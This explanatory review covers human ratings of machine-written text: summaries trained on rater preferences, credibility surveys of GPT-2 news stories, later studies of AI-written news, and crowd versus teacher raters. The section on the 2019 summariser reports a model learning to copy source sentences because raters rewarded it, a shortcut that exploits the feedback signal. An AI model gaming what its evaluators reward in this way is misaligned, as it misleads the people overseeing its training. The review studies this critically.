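Ziegler and colleagues used Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They cut each text to at most 500 tokens and added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read"), which prompts even a base model to continue with a summary. The reference summaries were those Reddit users had added to their own posts and the bullet-point highlights published with the news articles.

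The researchers compared several systems. The supervised model was GPT-2 fine-tuned to imitate the references. The rater-trained model was trained without references, using 60,000 human choices that the researchers collected during training. A combined model was trained first on the references and then on human choices. The simplest system, lead-3, copied the first three sentences of the text.

For each pair of systems, three raters chose the better summary of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided the winner. The ROUGE figures in the table are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

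| System | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Rater-trained model's win rate against it, Reddit | Rater-trained model's win rate against it, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater-trained model | 11.2 | 28.7 | | |
| Base model | 10.6 | 20.6 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 11.9 | 31.1 | 97% | 80% |
| Combined model | 12.5 | 31.6 | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 11.8 | 31.6 | 45% | 40% |
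| Human-written references | | | 96% | 84% |

The supervised model scored higher on ROUGE than the rater-trained model for both kinds of text, but raters preferred the rater-trained model by a wide margin. Majority voting doesn't explain that margin, since a 97% win rate by majority vote corresponds to roughly 90% for an individual rater.

Two results worried the researchers. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, by margins that are hard to believe for a model as weak as GPT-2. They also slightly preferred lead-3, which just copies the first three sentences of the text, to the model's summaries, even though the model had been trained on 60,000 human choices.

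The win rates are also less stable than their size suggests. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000, but 79% against one trained on 15,000. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the loss to noise. Differences of ten points between trained models therefore mean little here, but the wins over the supervised model and the references are far larger.

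### What the model had learned to do

The rater-trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The combined model did so 6% and 30% of the time.

Where the fine-tuned model copied from depended on the text. Its summaries began with the text's first three words for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey" and 1.4% of articles that opened with a short label and a colon. The researchers therefore called their models "smart copiers". However, the base model almost never copied these openings either, so the raters may not have taught the fine-tuned model to skip them.

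The researchers also checked 30 summaries per model for each kind of text and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

| Model | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Combined model | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Rater-trained model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The supervised and combined models wrote in their own words but often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false one. Such errors barely lower a ROUGE score, as in the nurse and doctor example. The combined model had the highest ROUGE score of any system compared on Reddit posts, but only 11 of its 30 summaries were accurate. The samples are small and the researchers judged their own models, but the difference between 26 and 11 accurate summaries is too big to be due to chance.

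### Accuracy or a shortcut?

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions said that a summary is bad if it includes information that isn't in the text, and they didn't mention copying. The base model sometimes copied, and its copied sentences were true, so raters chose them and training made copying more common.

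This explains the wins over other models well. The rater-trained model was more accurate than any of them, and raters preferred it by the smallest margin over the combined model, the most accurate of the other three. But it doesn't obviously explain why raters preferred copied text to references. A person who summarises a text presumably gets the facts right, so copying should have had little advantage in accuracy.

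The other explanation is that raters used copying as a quick check. They could see in seconds whether a sentence appeared in the article, without the careful reading needed to judge whether a paraphrase was faithful. Raters who looked mainly for copied sentences would reject most human-written summaries. The researchers suspected this but had no direct evidence, such as how long raters spent on each choice. Collecting choices during training made quality control harder, and they didn't notice the problem in time.

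*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers trained and supervised their raters much more closely this time. On news, these raters also preferred the first three sentences to the references, giving the sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. The researchers then read 143 of the comparisons themselves, including 20 in which a rater had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

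So the references for news were often poor summaries, and careful raters had good reason to reject them. The copied openings were also about 50% longer, so they could cover more. Adjusting for length lowered their average score to 5.68, only slightly above the references. In the 2019 experiment, the references had a further disadvantage because they summarised the full article, but raters apparently saw only the first 500 tokens. A true statement about a later paragraph would have looked invented.

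In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's own summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did badly on Reddit posts with their raters. The later result makes sense, since a news article usually opens with its main facts and a personal story usually doesn't. The two Reddit datasets differed, because the later one kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and left out forums that a general reader would find hard to follow. Even so, such a large change suggests that the 2019 raters were applying a poor standard.

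The agreement figures from 2019 also suggest that raters shared a criterion that the researchers did not. On Reddit summaries, two raters picked the same one of four texts 46% of the time, but a rater and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. If the raters were just careless, they should agree with each other no more than they agree with the researchers. For sentiment, two raters agreed 38% of the time, and a rater and a researcher 44%. This is only weak evidence, because each figure has a margin of two to five points.

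Accuracy is therefore enough to explain the wins over other models and much of the preference on news. The shortcut, or something like it, is most plausible as an explanation for the Reddit references.

### Closer work with raters

Stiennon and colleagues changed almost everything about how they worked with raters. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush. During paid training, new raters sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

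The task also made it harder for raters to take shortcuts. Before seeing the post, they had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

The researchers stayed in contact throughout, using a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, so they had time to find bad work before a model learned from it.

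| Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Rater and researcher agree | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers agree | 61% | 73% |

The rise in agreement from 38% to 77% exaggerates the improvement, because two people are more likely to agree when there are only two options. It is fairer to compare each figure with how often researchers agreed among themselves. Raters fell 23 points short of that level in 2019 but reached it in 2020. The 77% comes from pairs of summaries by one early model and excludes cases where anyone was undecided. In the main evaluation, raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time.

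Raters had partly learned to choose as the researchers would. That is useful when researchers know what they want, as they mostly do for summaries, but other readers might choose differently. Stiennon and colleagues say that researchers' judgements should not be the standard for tasks where people disagree about what is good, and that the people affected should help set it.

The new model no longer relied on copying. On a measure of how much of a summary's wording follows the post, the larger rater-trained model scored 46% and a supervised model of the same size scored 49%. Better raters may not be the only reason, because this model started from supervised training, as did the combined model from 2019, which also copied much less. Raters still preferred the new model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length, which is a more believable figure than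 96%.

More dependable judgements also let the researchers test ROUGE on individual pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from a supervised model, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one the rater preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from the rater-trained model, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A reward model trained on the raters' choices still matched the rater's preference 62% of the time. It also detected the nurse-and-doctor error well: it scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles reversed about 97% of the time. ROUGE may still be able to separate a very bad system from a decent one, as it did with the base model on news, but it was useless for choosing between two summaries by the best model in this experiment.

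### Asking for problems instead of a preference

Even well-trained raters disagree when each summary has a different fault. Stiennon and colleagues give an example they chose for its difficulty. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both worries but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on dresses. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

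All seven might have agreed about what was wrong with each summary and differed only on which fault was worse. Ziegler and colleagues used this reasoning in 2019 when they proposed asking raters to describe a problem or suggest a correction instead of choosing the best summary. Two raters may name different problems, but each can probably see that the other's is real. Raters' work would also be easier to check.

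Written criticism is useful for training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a model that learned from summaries revised in response to people's comments. With only 100 samples of written feedback, its summaries won 51% (±5 points) of comparisons with human-written ones. A model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries won 44%. But these win rates again measure overall preferences, so they don't show whether two critics would find the same faults.

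*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) provides better evidence on that. The systems it tested turned structured data, such as weather records, hockey results and phone specifications, into short texts. Three researchers from the project marked every error in 240 texts by four systems and sorted the errors by type. For example, the data might give an actor's birth year as 1981, while the text describes someone born in 1991 who "used to be a popular" performer. The year counts as an incorrect fact. "Popular" counts as not checkable, because the data don't mention popularity. "Used to be" counts as misleading, because it implies that the actor has died or retired. A fourth type, "other", covers bad grammar, repetition and irrelevant remarks.

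The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a form of chance-corrected agreement, for three ways of comparing the raters' marks.

| What is compared | All errors | Incorrect fact | Not checkable | Misleading | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Average number of errors per system | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.87 |

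Agreement on individual words was only fair, partly because raters drew the boundaries of an error differently. One might mark "5000 mAh" as wrong and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Raters also disagreed on the number of errors in a text, which boundaries don't affect. Agreement on the number of incorrect facts was only 0.55, so some raters were finding errors that others missed or didn't count.

Agreement about systems was high partly because averaging usually raises agreement, and partly because the systems were very different. On hockey results, the best averaged 0.22 errors per text and the worst 4.47, so even rough counting would have separated them. Comparing two systems of similar quality would be a harder test.

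Averaging made no difference for misleading passages. The raters didn't agree on which words were misleading, how many misleading passages a text had, or which systems were most misleading. Such passages may have been rare, which makes agreement harder to measure, but that is unlikely to be the main reason. Two language models that checked the same texts also differed widely, with one marking 35 misleading passages and the other 95. Raters can check a wrong birth year against the data, but to call a phrase misleading they have to guess what other readers will conclude from it.

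The proposal therefore works best for errors that a rater can check against a source, and even then mainly for comparing systems. It is still unclear whether it works better than asking for a preference, because Song and colleagues didn't ask the same people which texts they preferred. They also didn't show raters each other's marks and ask whether the errors were real, so they didn't test the kind of agreement that Ziegler and colleagues had predicted. All three raters were specialists in this kind of text, and crowd workers might agree less.

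Counting errors would not have caught the copying either, because a summary made of copied sentences contains almost no false statements. Song and colleagues told their raters not to count omissions, and measured separately how much of the data each text covered. But omission is one of the main faults in summaries, as the news references showed. On an error count like theirs, the copying model of 2019 would again have beaten the models that paraphrased. Raters would have penalised it only if their instructions had listed copying, or leaving out the main point, as a problem.

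## Credibility ratings of GPT-2 news stories

In 2019, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, founder of Politiwatch, ran surveys that asked people to judge the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. Unlike the raters who judged GPT-2's summaries, these raters had no original text to check the stories against, so they had to rely on the prose and their own knowledge. OpenAI used the results in deciding whether to release its largest model.

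GPT-2 came in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company therefore released the smallest model in February 2019 and a larger one every few months until November, to allow time to study the risks.

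OpenAI considered credibility ratings when deciding whether to release larger versions of GPT-2. When it released the 774M model in August, it reported that 72% of one group of raters had found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for the *New York Times*. It wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November, OpenAI released the 1.5B model, whose stories had an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 774M model's 6.72. It wrote that this small increase made it "more inclined to release" the model. Its other reasons were that it had found no strong evidence of misuse and that outsiders could already build similar models.

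### One Times article and hand-picked continuations

The first experiment used a real *Times* article about North Korea's protest over a cargo ship that the United States had seized. Kreps and McCain used GPT-2 to generate continuations from the article's opening. Each rater read either the original article or one of the continuations, then rated the story as very credible, somewhat credible, not very credible or not at all credible.

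Kreps, McCain and Brundage later published this experiment and two others in a political science journal, as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). OpenAI gave them early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Brundage worked there, but Kreps paid for the research herself. The article's *Appendix* (2020) lists 501 to 507 raters for each of the three larger models. All came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

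The stories were not typical of GPT-2's writing, because the researchers generated a batch of continuations from each model and kept the best, to imitate a propagandist with time to choose. Solaiman and colleagues describe the selection in one footnote as the most readable three or four of 20, and in another as the best two or three of 25. Every story also began with one or two paragraphs from the *Times*, so raters were partly judging real journalism.

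About 66% of raters found the 355M model's stories credible, which presumably means they chose one of the top two answers. The figure was around 75% for the 774M and 1.5B models, about the same as for the *Times* article. This comparison is imprecise because roughly 400 people read each larger model's stories and apparently only about 100 read the *Times* article alongside them, so the difference has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. The article's rating also varied between groups of raters, from the 83% that OpenAI reported in August to about 75%.

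The selection seems to have been looser than the researchers describe. The appendix gives examples of errors that ruled a story out. In one, Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which doesn't exist. In another, DPRK stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in stories by the 355M model that the same appendix includes among those shown to raters. A third story by that model has an ambassador talking about "legitimate game-show celebrations". So about two-thirds of raters accepted stories with mistakes that the researchers considered obvious.

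The comparison between models is weaker than the comparison with the *Times*. Each model was represented by only three or four stories, so one lucky continuation could make a model look good. One story by the 774M model scored higher than both the real article and the 1.5B model's stories. The prompts also differed, since all of the 355M model's stories began with two paragraphs from the *Times*, while half of the 1.5B model's stories began with only one.

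### The automated experiment and its credibility index

In October 2019 Kreps and McCain repeated the comparison without choosing the stories by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of the same article. A short program called StoryCleaner then deleted advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished last lines, but kept every story, however bad. About 200 raters per model each read a different story.

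Raters answered the earlier question about credibility and then three more specific ones: how believable the story was, how accurate it was, and how clearly it explained the event. Each answer counted from 1 to 4, with 4 the best. The three specific answers make up the credibility index:

credibility index = believable + accurate + clear − 2

The three answers add up to between 3 and 12, so subtracting 2 puts the sum on a scale from 1 to 10. A rater who finds a story somewhat believable, somewhat accurate and somewhat clear gives three answers of 3, which add up to 9 and give an index of 7. A rater who finds a story very believable and very clear but not at all accurate answers 4, 4 and 1, which also gives an index of 7. The index alone therefore doesn't show whether the rater thought the story was somewhat accurate or not accurate at all.

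The accuracy ratings also measure only how accurate a story seemed. Raters had no source to compare it with, and most could not have known who North Korea's ambassador was. Solaiman and colleagues report that ratings of clarity and believability varied less between models than ratings of accuracy did, which is one reason the overall scores were so close.

This experiment did not include the *Times* article. An average of 6.91 means a typical rater gave answers close to "somewhat" on all three questions, but the real article might have received 7 or 9 from the same people. The index can therefore rank the three models but can't show how close any of them came to professional journalism.

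The journal article reports a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, above 0.85, but its appendix gives 0.80, 0.81 and 0.84 for the three models. The difference may come from the number of questions. The appendix's text describes a calculation with four questions, including the general one about credibility, but its table lists three. If the fourth question correlated with the others as closely as they did with one another, including it would raise alpha to between 0.84 and 0.87. With any of these values, raters who found a story believable also tended to find it accurate and clear.

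### Two published sets of averages

OpenAI's report and the journal article describe the same experiment but give different results for the smallest of the three models.

| Model | Average index, OpenAI's report (2019) | Average index, journal article (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 6.65 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 6.93 |

In the report, the 355M model scores significantly lower than the other two, while in the article the three averages are statistically indistinguishable. Each conclusion follows from the numbers in its source. The figures used to calculate Cronbach's alpha imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so with 200 raters per model, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 0.4. The report's gap of 0.65 is clearly outside that margin, and the article's gap of 0.28 is inside it.

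Neither OpenAI's report nor the article's appendix explains the change. The report lists 200 raters for the 355M model and the appendix lists 203, but the three extra raters can't account for the difference. Even if all three had given a perfect 10, the average would have risen only from 6.07 to 6.13.

Another table in the appendix is incompatible with the article's averages. It reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two models by the share of raters who gave each possible score or lower. Where the 355M and 774M models differ most, this share is 61 percentage points higher for the 355M model, meaning more of its raters gave low scores. The share for the 774M model is never more than about 5.5 points higher.

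The difference between two averages on this index equals the sum of the gaps at the scores from 1 to 9. If one gap is 0.61 and each of the other eight offsets it by at most 0.055, the averages must differ by at least 0.17. The article's averages differ by 0.07, so they can't come from the same scores as the test. OpenAI's difference of 0.65 is possible only if almost all of it arose at a single point on the scale, which would be strange for 200 people's opinions.

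The researchers may have found a mistake in the 355M model's scores after 2019, corrected the averages and left an old test in the appendix. They put their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so recalculating the three averages from the individual answers should show which set is right. Until someone explains the difference, the claim that people found the 355M model's unselected stories less credible is unreliable.

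OpenAI based its decision on a comparison between the 1.5B model and the 774M model, which was already public. The gap between them is about 0.2 in both versions, so the decision didn't depend on the disputed number. With a margin of error of 0.4, the true difference could be zero or as much as 0.6, nearly as large as the one OpenAI had called significant. The researchers would have needed about 1,600 raters per model, instead of 200, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.19. The result was weak evidence that the larger model added little, and it came from continuations of a single sentence about North Korea.

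### What one rater per story leaves unknown

Because each rater read a different story, the average covers 200 stories, and a few unusually good or bad ones hardly affect it, unlike in the first experiment. For a fixed number of raters who each read one story, this design is an efficient way to estimate how credible a model's stories are in general.

No two people judged the same text, so inter-rater agreement cannot be calculated. If one story scores 3 and another 9, the second may be far better written, or the first may have gone to someone who distrusts all news. The spread of about 2 points combines both causes, and the data cannot separate them. Having five people read each of 40 stories would have used the same number of raters and allowed a rough estimate of each cause's contribution, but the average would have been less certain.

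The evidence that the 1.5B model's best stories were more credible than the 774M model's is weak. Kreps and McCain drew that conclusion, and Solaiman and colleagues describe the larger model's advantage as mainly one of "greater peak performance". In OpenAI's report, 19 of the 200 raters gave the 1.5B model's stories perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Only one person read each of those stories, so the high scores could also reflect generous raters.

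The researchers also surveyed raters about one model at a time, over two days, rather than assigning raters to models at random. The groups were similar in age and politics, but the share with a college degree rose from 58% for the 355M model to 64% for the 1.5B model. In the researchers' partisanship experiment, raters with degrees were generally less likely to find stories credible, so the difference in education would, if anything, have slightly lowered the 1.5B model's score.

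### Errors noticed and explained away

Raters in the automated experiment also explained what they had in mind when they called a story credible or not. OpenAI's report prints a selection of their answers, which can show how people reasoned but not how common each kind of reasoning was.

Many raters judged the stories by their form, mentioning quotations, details, named officials or a lack of opinion. GPT-2 could imitate all of these without any information about the event. One rater praised a story by the 355M model as "very well researched". Others said the stories lacked things they expected from a newspaper, such as dates and references.

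Some raters compared the story with what they already believed about the world. One believed a story because it "fits with how N. Korea behave". Another wrote, "All bets are off with Trump as president." A reader who expects erratic behaviour from both governments has little reason to reject an odd report about them. Other raters made the same kind of comparison and disbelieved the story. One thought President Trump would have reacted more violently, and another reasoned that such an event would have been on the news.

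Raters did notice errors. One pointed out that in one story the United States had no place on the UN Security Council, and another that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars with North Korea. But Solaiman and colleagues report many cases in which people saw inaccuracies or missing sources and still gave the story's plausibility as the reason for their score. They conclude that believability matters more to readers than accuracy, though the index weights the two equally.

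Credibility is a problematic measure of writing quality because readers can excuse a false statement in a news story by blaming a careless reporter or strange events. In the summary experiments, raters who found a false statement had a reason to reject the text. The 355M model made more such mistakes than better models did, so readers' willingness to excuse them would narrow the gap in credibility ratings.

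### Partisanship and a misinformation warning

The remaining experiment in the journal article tested whether people believe machine-written news more readily when it suits their politics. On 9 September 2019, 1,506 raters each read one story about Central American migrants travelling towards the US border. The original stories came from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the centrist Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. For each outlet, raters saw either the original, a continuation of its first sentence by the 1.5B model, or the same continuation with a warning above it. That made nine groups of about 167 people.

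Two people ranked 20 continuations by their errors and coherence, and the researchers used the best. Even so, the Associated Press version turns abruptly near its end to a meeting held by the president of Ukraine, and the Fox version mentions law enforcement "inside NASA". The warning told readers that the article might contain false or misleading information, doctored images and false attributions, as well as AI-generated content, and that they should not be fooled.

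Kreps and colleagues report in a summary of the article that Democrats found the original *Huffington Post* story most credible and Republicans the original Fox story, although no story named its outlet. The *Huffington Post* story was about gay and transgender migrants reaching Tijuana, while the Fox story was about migrants with criminal records. Raters may therefore have been reacting to which events they found likely or important as much as to the slant of the writing.

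The warning had uneven effects:

| Machine-written story | Democrats, with the warning | Republicans, with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| *Huffington Post* version | Found it less credible | Found it less credible |
| Fox News version | No change, as few believed it without the warning | No clear result in the summary |

Republicans readily accepted the warning when it was attached to a story that didn't suit them. Democrats believed the Fox version so little that a warning could hardly lower their belief. A warning can lower belief only among people who would otherwise believe the story, so its average effect depends on who reads it. Women were almost 10% more likely than men to call a story credible despite the warning.

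These party differences are based on small groups. Republicans made up 28% of the sample and Democrats 47%, which leaves about 47 Republicans and 78 Democrats for each version of each story. The warning's effect on one party's view of one story therefore has a margin of error of roughly 16 to 20 percentage points. The study would detect a large effect but could miss a smaller one, so finding no effect for one party on one story is weak evidence that there was none.

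The researchers also never put the warning on a genuine article, so they can't say whether it helped people recognise false stories or would have made them doubt any story. Nor can they attribute the effect to the mention of AI, because the same two sentences warned of several kinds of deception. A label saying only that AI wrote a story may have a much smaller effect. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* reviews 47 studies of such labels and related cues. Most of the 28 that reported a direction for the effect on credibility found either no effect or one that depended on circumstances.

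None of the stories changed raters' views on immigration policy. After reading, raters said whether immigration should increase or decrease and whether they favoured more walls on the Mexican border. Republicans supported more walls and Democrats opposed them, regardless of which story they had read or whether it carried a warning.

This is good evidence that one fabricated story changed opinion no more than a real one did, but the stories may still have had some influence. Every group read something about migrants and nobody answered the immigration questions beforehand, so the study could not have detected an effect common to all nine groups. A single article was also unlikely to change many minds on a subject that Americans had been arguing about for years.

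### Credible, true, persuasive and human-sounding

Readers in these surveys were asked whether a story was credible, but never who had written it. People who wrote about the surveys still often treated a credible story as one that readers took for human work. MIT Technology Review reported that readers had believed GPT-2's outputs "to be genuine news articles" nearly as often as those from the *Times*. Kreps and colleagues themselves conclude that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" between AI and human text.

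Whether readers believe a text can easily differ from whether they think a human wrote it. They may disbelieve propaganda that they are sure a human wrote, or completely trust a weather report that they guess is automatic. In the free-text answers, several raters suspected "fake news", but none suggested that the story lacked a human author. This is weak evidence that GPT-2 passed for human, because in 2019 few people would have thought of a machine unless someone asked.

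In these surveys, whether readers believed a story was only loosely related to whether it was true. Kreps and McCain opened a magazine article, reprinted by Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, with the paragraph about Ted Lieu's imaginary committee and then called it "complete and utter garbage". It was one of the stories that raters had judged for credibility. Between a sixth and a quarter of those who read the real *Times* article were not convinced by it.

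*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a later experiment by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people read tweets and judged whether each was true and whether a human or a machine had written it. They couldn't tell the tweets of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, from those of real users, but they were good at recognising false tweets, scoring 0.92 for those by humans and 0.89 for those by GPT-3.

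GPT-2's stories didn't change readers' policy views, which isn't surprising, because they imitated news reports and didn't argue for a position. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had people select short messages that GPT-3 had written for or against a policy. Survey respondents who read the selected messages changed their positions on sanctions against China and withdrawal from Afghanistan. GPT-3 was a stronger model and had a different task, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the change in views.

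Messages can also persuade without seeming any more human. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, about 94% of those who read a machine-written message thought a human had written it, as did about 95% of those who read a human-written one. But raters considered the writers of the machine-written messages better informed, a difference that a test of whether the text sounded human would have missed.

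### Larger and newer models

Solaiman and colleagues concluded from the Cornell surveys that larger models bring diminishing returns in how well their text deceives people. OpenAI's figures fit this conclusion, since roughly doubling the model from 355M to 774M raised the credibility index by 0.65 and doubling it again raised it by only 0.19. In the journal article's figures, the first doubling adds 0.07 and the second 0.21, but both increases are smaller than the margin of error, so they don't show a trend in either direction. The case for diminishing returns in the automated experiment therefore depends on the one average that the researchers later changed.

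The hand-picked stories separately support the idea, since those from the 774M and 1.5B models both scored about 75%. But the *Times* article also scored about 75%, which suggests a simpler reason for the levelling off. Once a model's stories are as credible as a newspaper's, their ratings have little room to rise, because many readers distrust newspapers too. A better model might make fewer errors, cover more subjects and not need a person to select its stories, and still get the same rating.

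After GPT-3 appeared, Kreps and McCain wrote for the Brookings Institution that it was "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-2" and predicted that the challenge to democratic debate would grow. Their prediction is compatible with a plateau in credibility, since text that is more reliable and cheaper to produce can do more harm even if readers find each story no more believable.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that people rate AI-written news about as credible as human-written news, or slightly more so. In the largest, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed 27,000 people in 27 European countries eight headlines about the war in Ukraine and asked how real each seemed, from 1 to 4. AI wrote four of the headlines and humans wrote the other four, and half of each group were false.

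| Headlines | Average perceived truth (1 to 4) | Rated "mostly" or "completely real" |
|---|---|---|
| By AI | 2.40 | 47% |
| By humans | 2.34 | 44% |
| Real news | 2.60 | 57% |
| Fake news | 2.15 | 34% |

Whether a headline was true affected its rating about seven times as much as whether AI or a human wrote it. The small advantage for AI is statistically clear for these headlines because there were so many participants. It may not hold for other headlines, because each person saw only two of each kind, and a single well-chosen headline could produce a gap of 0.06. People with more education or higher scores on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, but they too rated AI and human headlines about equally.

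Smaller experiments also found a near tie. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) used news about South Africa and a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). AI-written fake stories averaged 3.37 and true stories 3.27. In the European experiment, however, people believed true headlines more. Differences in the topics and stories could explain this, and so could the length of the texts, since a full article has room for reassuring detail that a headline lacks.

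*Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news* reports an experiment in which 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated news on seven separate qualities, a finer breakdown than the Cornell index gave. The students rated the AI-written news higher on readability, coverage, sentence structure and especially headline relevance, where it averaged 5.60 against 5.00. Their ratings of factual accuracy and use of sources did not differ significantly between the AI-written and human-written news. An index that added these ratings together would favour the AI text, mainly because of its presentation.

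There is less evidence on the effect of size in newer models. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) gave people separate sliders for whether a human had written a news text and whether it was legitimate, to avoid confusing authorship with truth. They compared six models, from small open ones with 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the authorship slider, where 0 means certainly a machine and 1 certainly a human, every model averaged between 0.44 and 0.55, with no significant difference between them. Above 7 billion parameters, size probably has little or no effect on how human a short news text sounds.

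The same experiment gives much weaker support for its main finding, that people can't tell machine text from human text. Machines wrote about 98% of the texts, so the comparison probably uses fewer than 50 judgements of human writing and could have missed a moderate difference. The published counts are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report that 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements, but they analyse 2,318. The newest model tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

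## Crowd workers, teachers and experienced readers as raters

Kreps and McCain recruited their raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, as do many researchers who evaluate generated text. Crowd workers are cheap and quick, but other people might rate the same text differently. To test this, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowd workers and English teachers rate the same stories.

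### The same stories, two kinds of rater

Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns and similar texts, then copied the most common design. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories from a given premise. For each prompt they used one story by a Reddit user and one by a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the forum, both cut to at most 150 words.

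Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt, and likability (how enjoyable it was). The crowd workers had to live in an English-speaking country and have an approval rate above 90% on at least 1,000 earlier tasks. Three English teachers rated the 200 human stories and, a week later, GPT-2's 200 stories, without being told that a machine had written the second set.

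| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Crowd, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Crowd, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, human stories, shown beside GPT-2's | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
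| Crowd, GPT-2 stories, shown beside human ones | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Crowd workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them about as highly as other workers scored human-written stories. The teachers found GPT-2's grammar just as good but rated its stories much lower on the other three qualities.

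Crowd workers' ratings also varied from day to day. Karpinska and colleagues ran the test of human stories three times with the same settings but different workers, and average likability ranged from 3.37 to 3.73. Human stories scored slightly below GPT-2's 3.42 on the first day and clearly above it on the second. If the 600 ratings in each run had been independent, two averages would rarely have differed by more than about 0.13 by chance. But a small fraction of the workers supplied most of the ratings, so each day's average depended heavily on who those workers were. The researchers repeated the test only for human stories, so nobody knows how much GPT-2's scores would have varied.

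Many workers barely read the stories. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. One worker's median was 13 seconds, a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds for that worker, because people open several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. When the researchers removed the fast workers from the second day's results, the coherence score for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, almost the same as the teachers' 4.38. Filtering by approval rate had not kept these workers out, because people who post tasks seldom reject work, and an estimated 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or more.

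### Expertise or a basis for comparison

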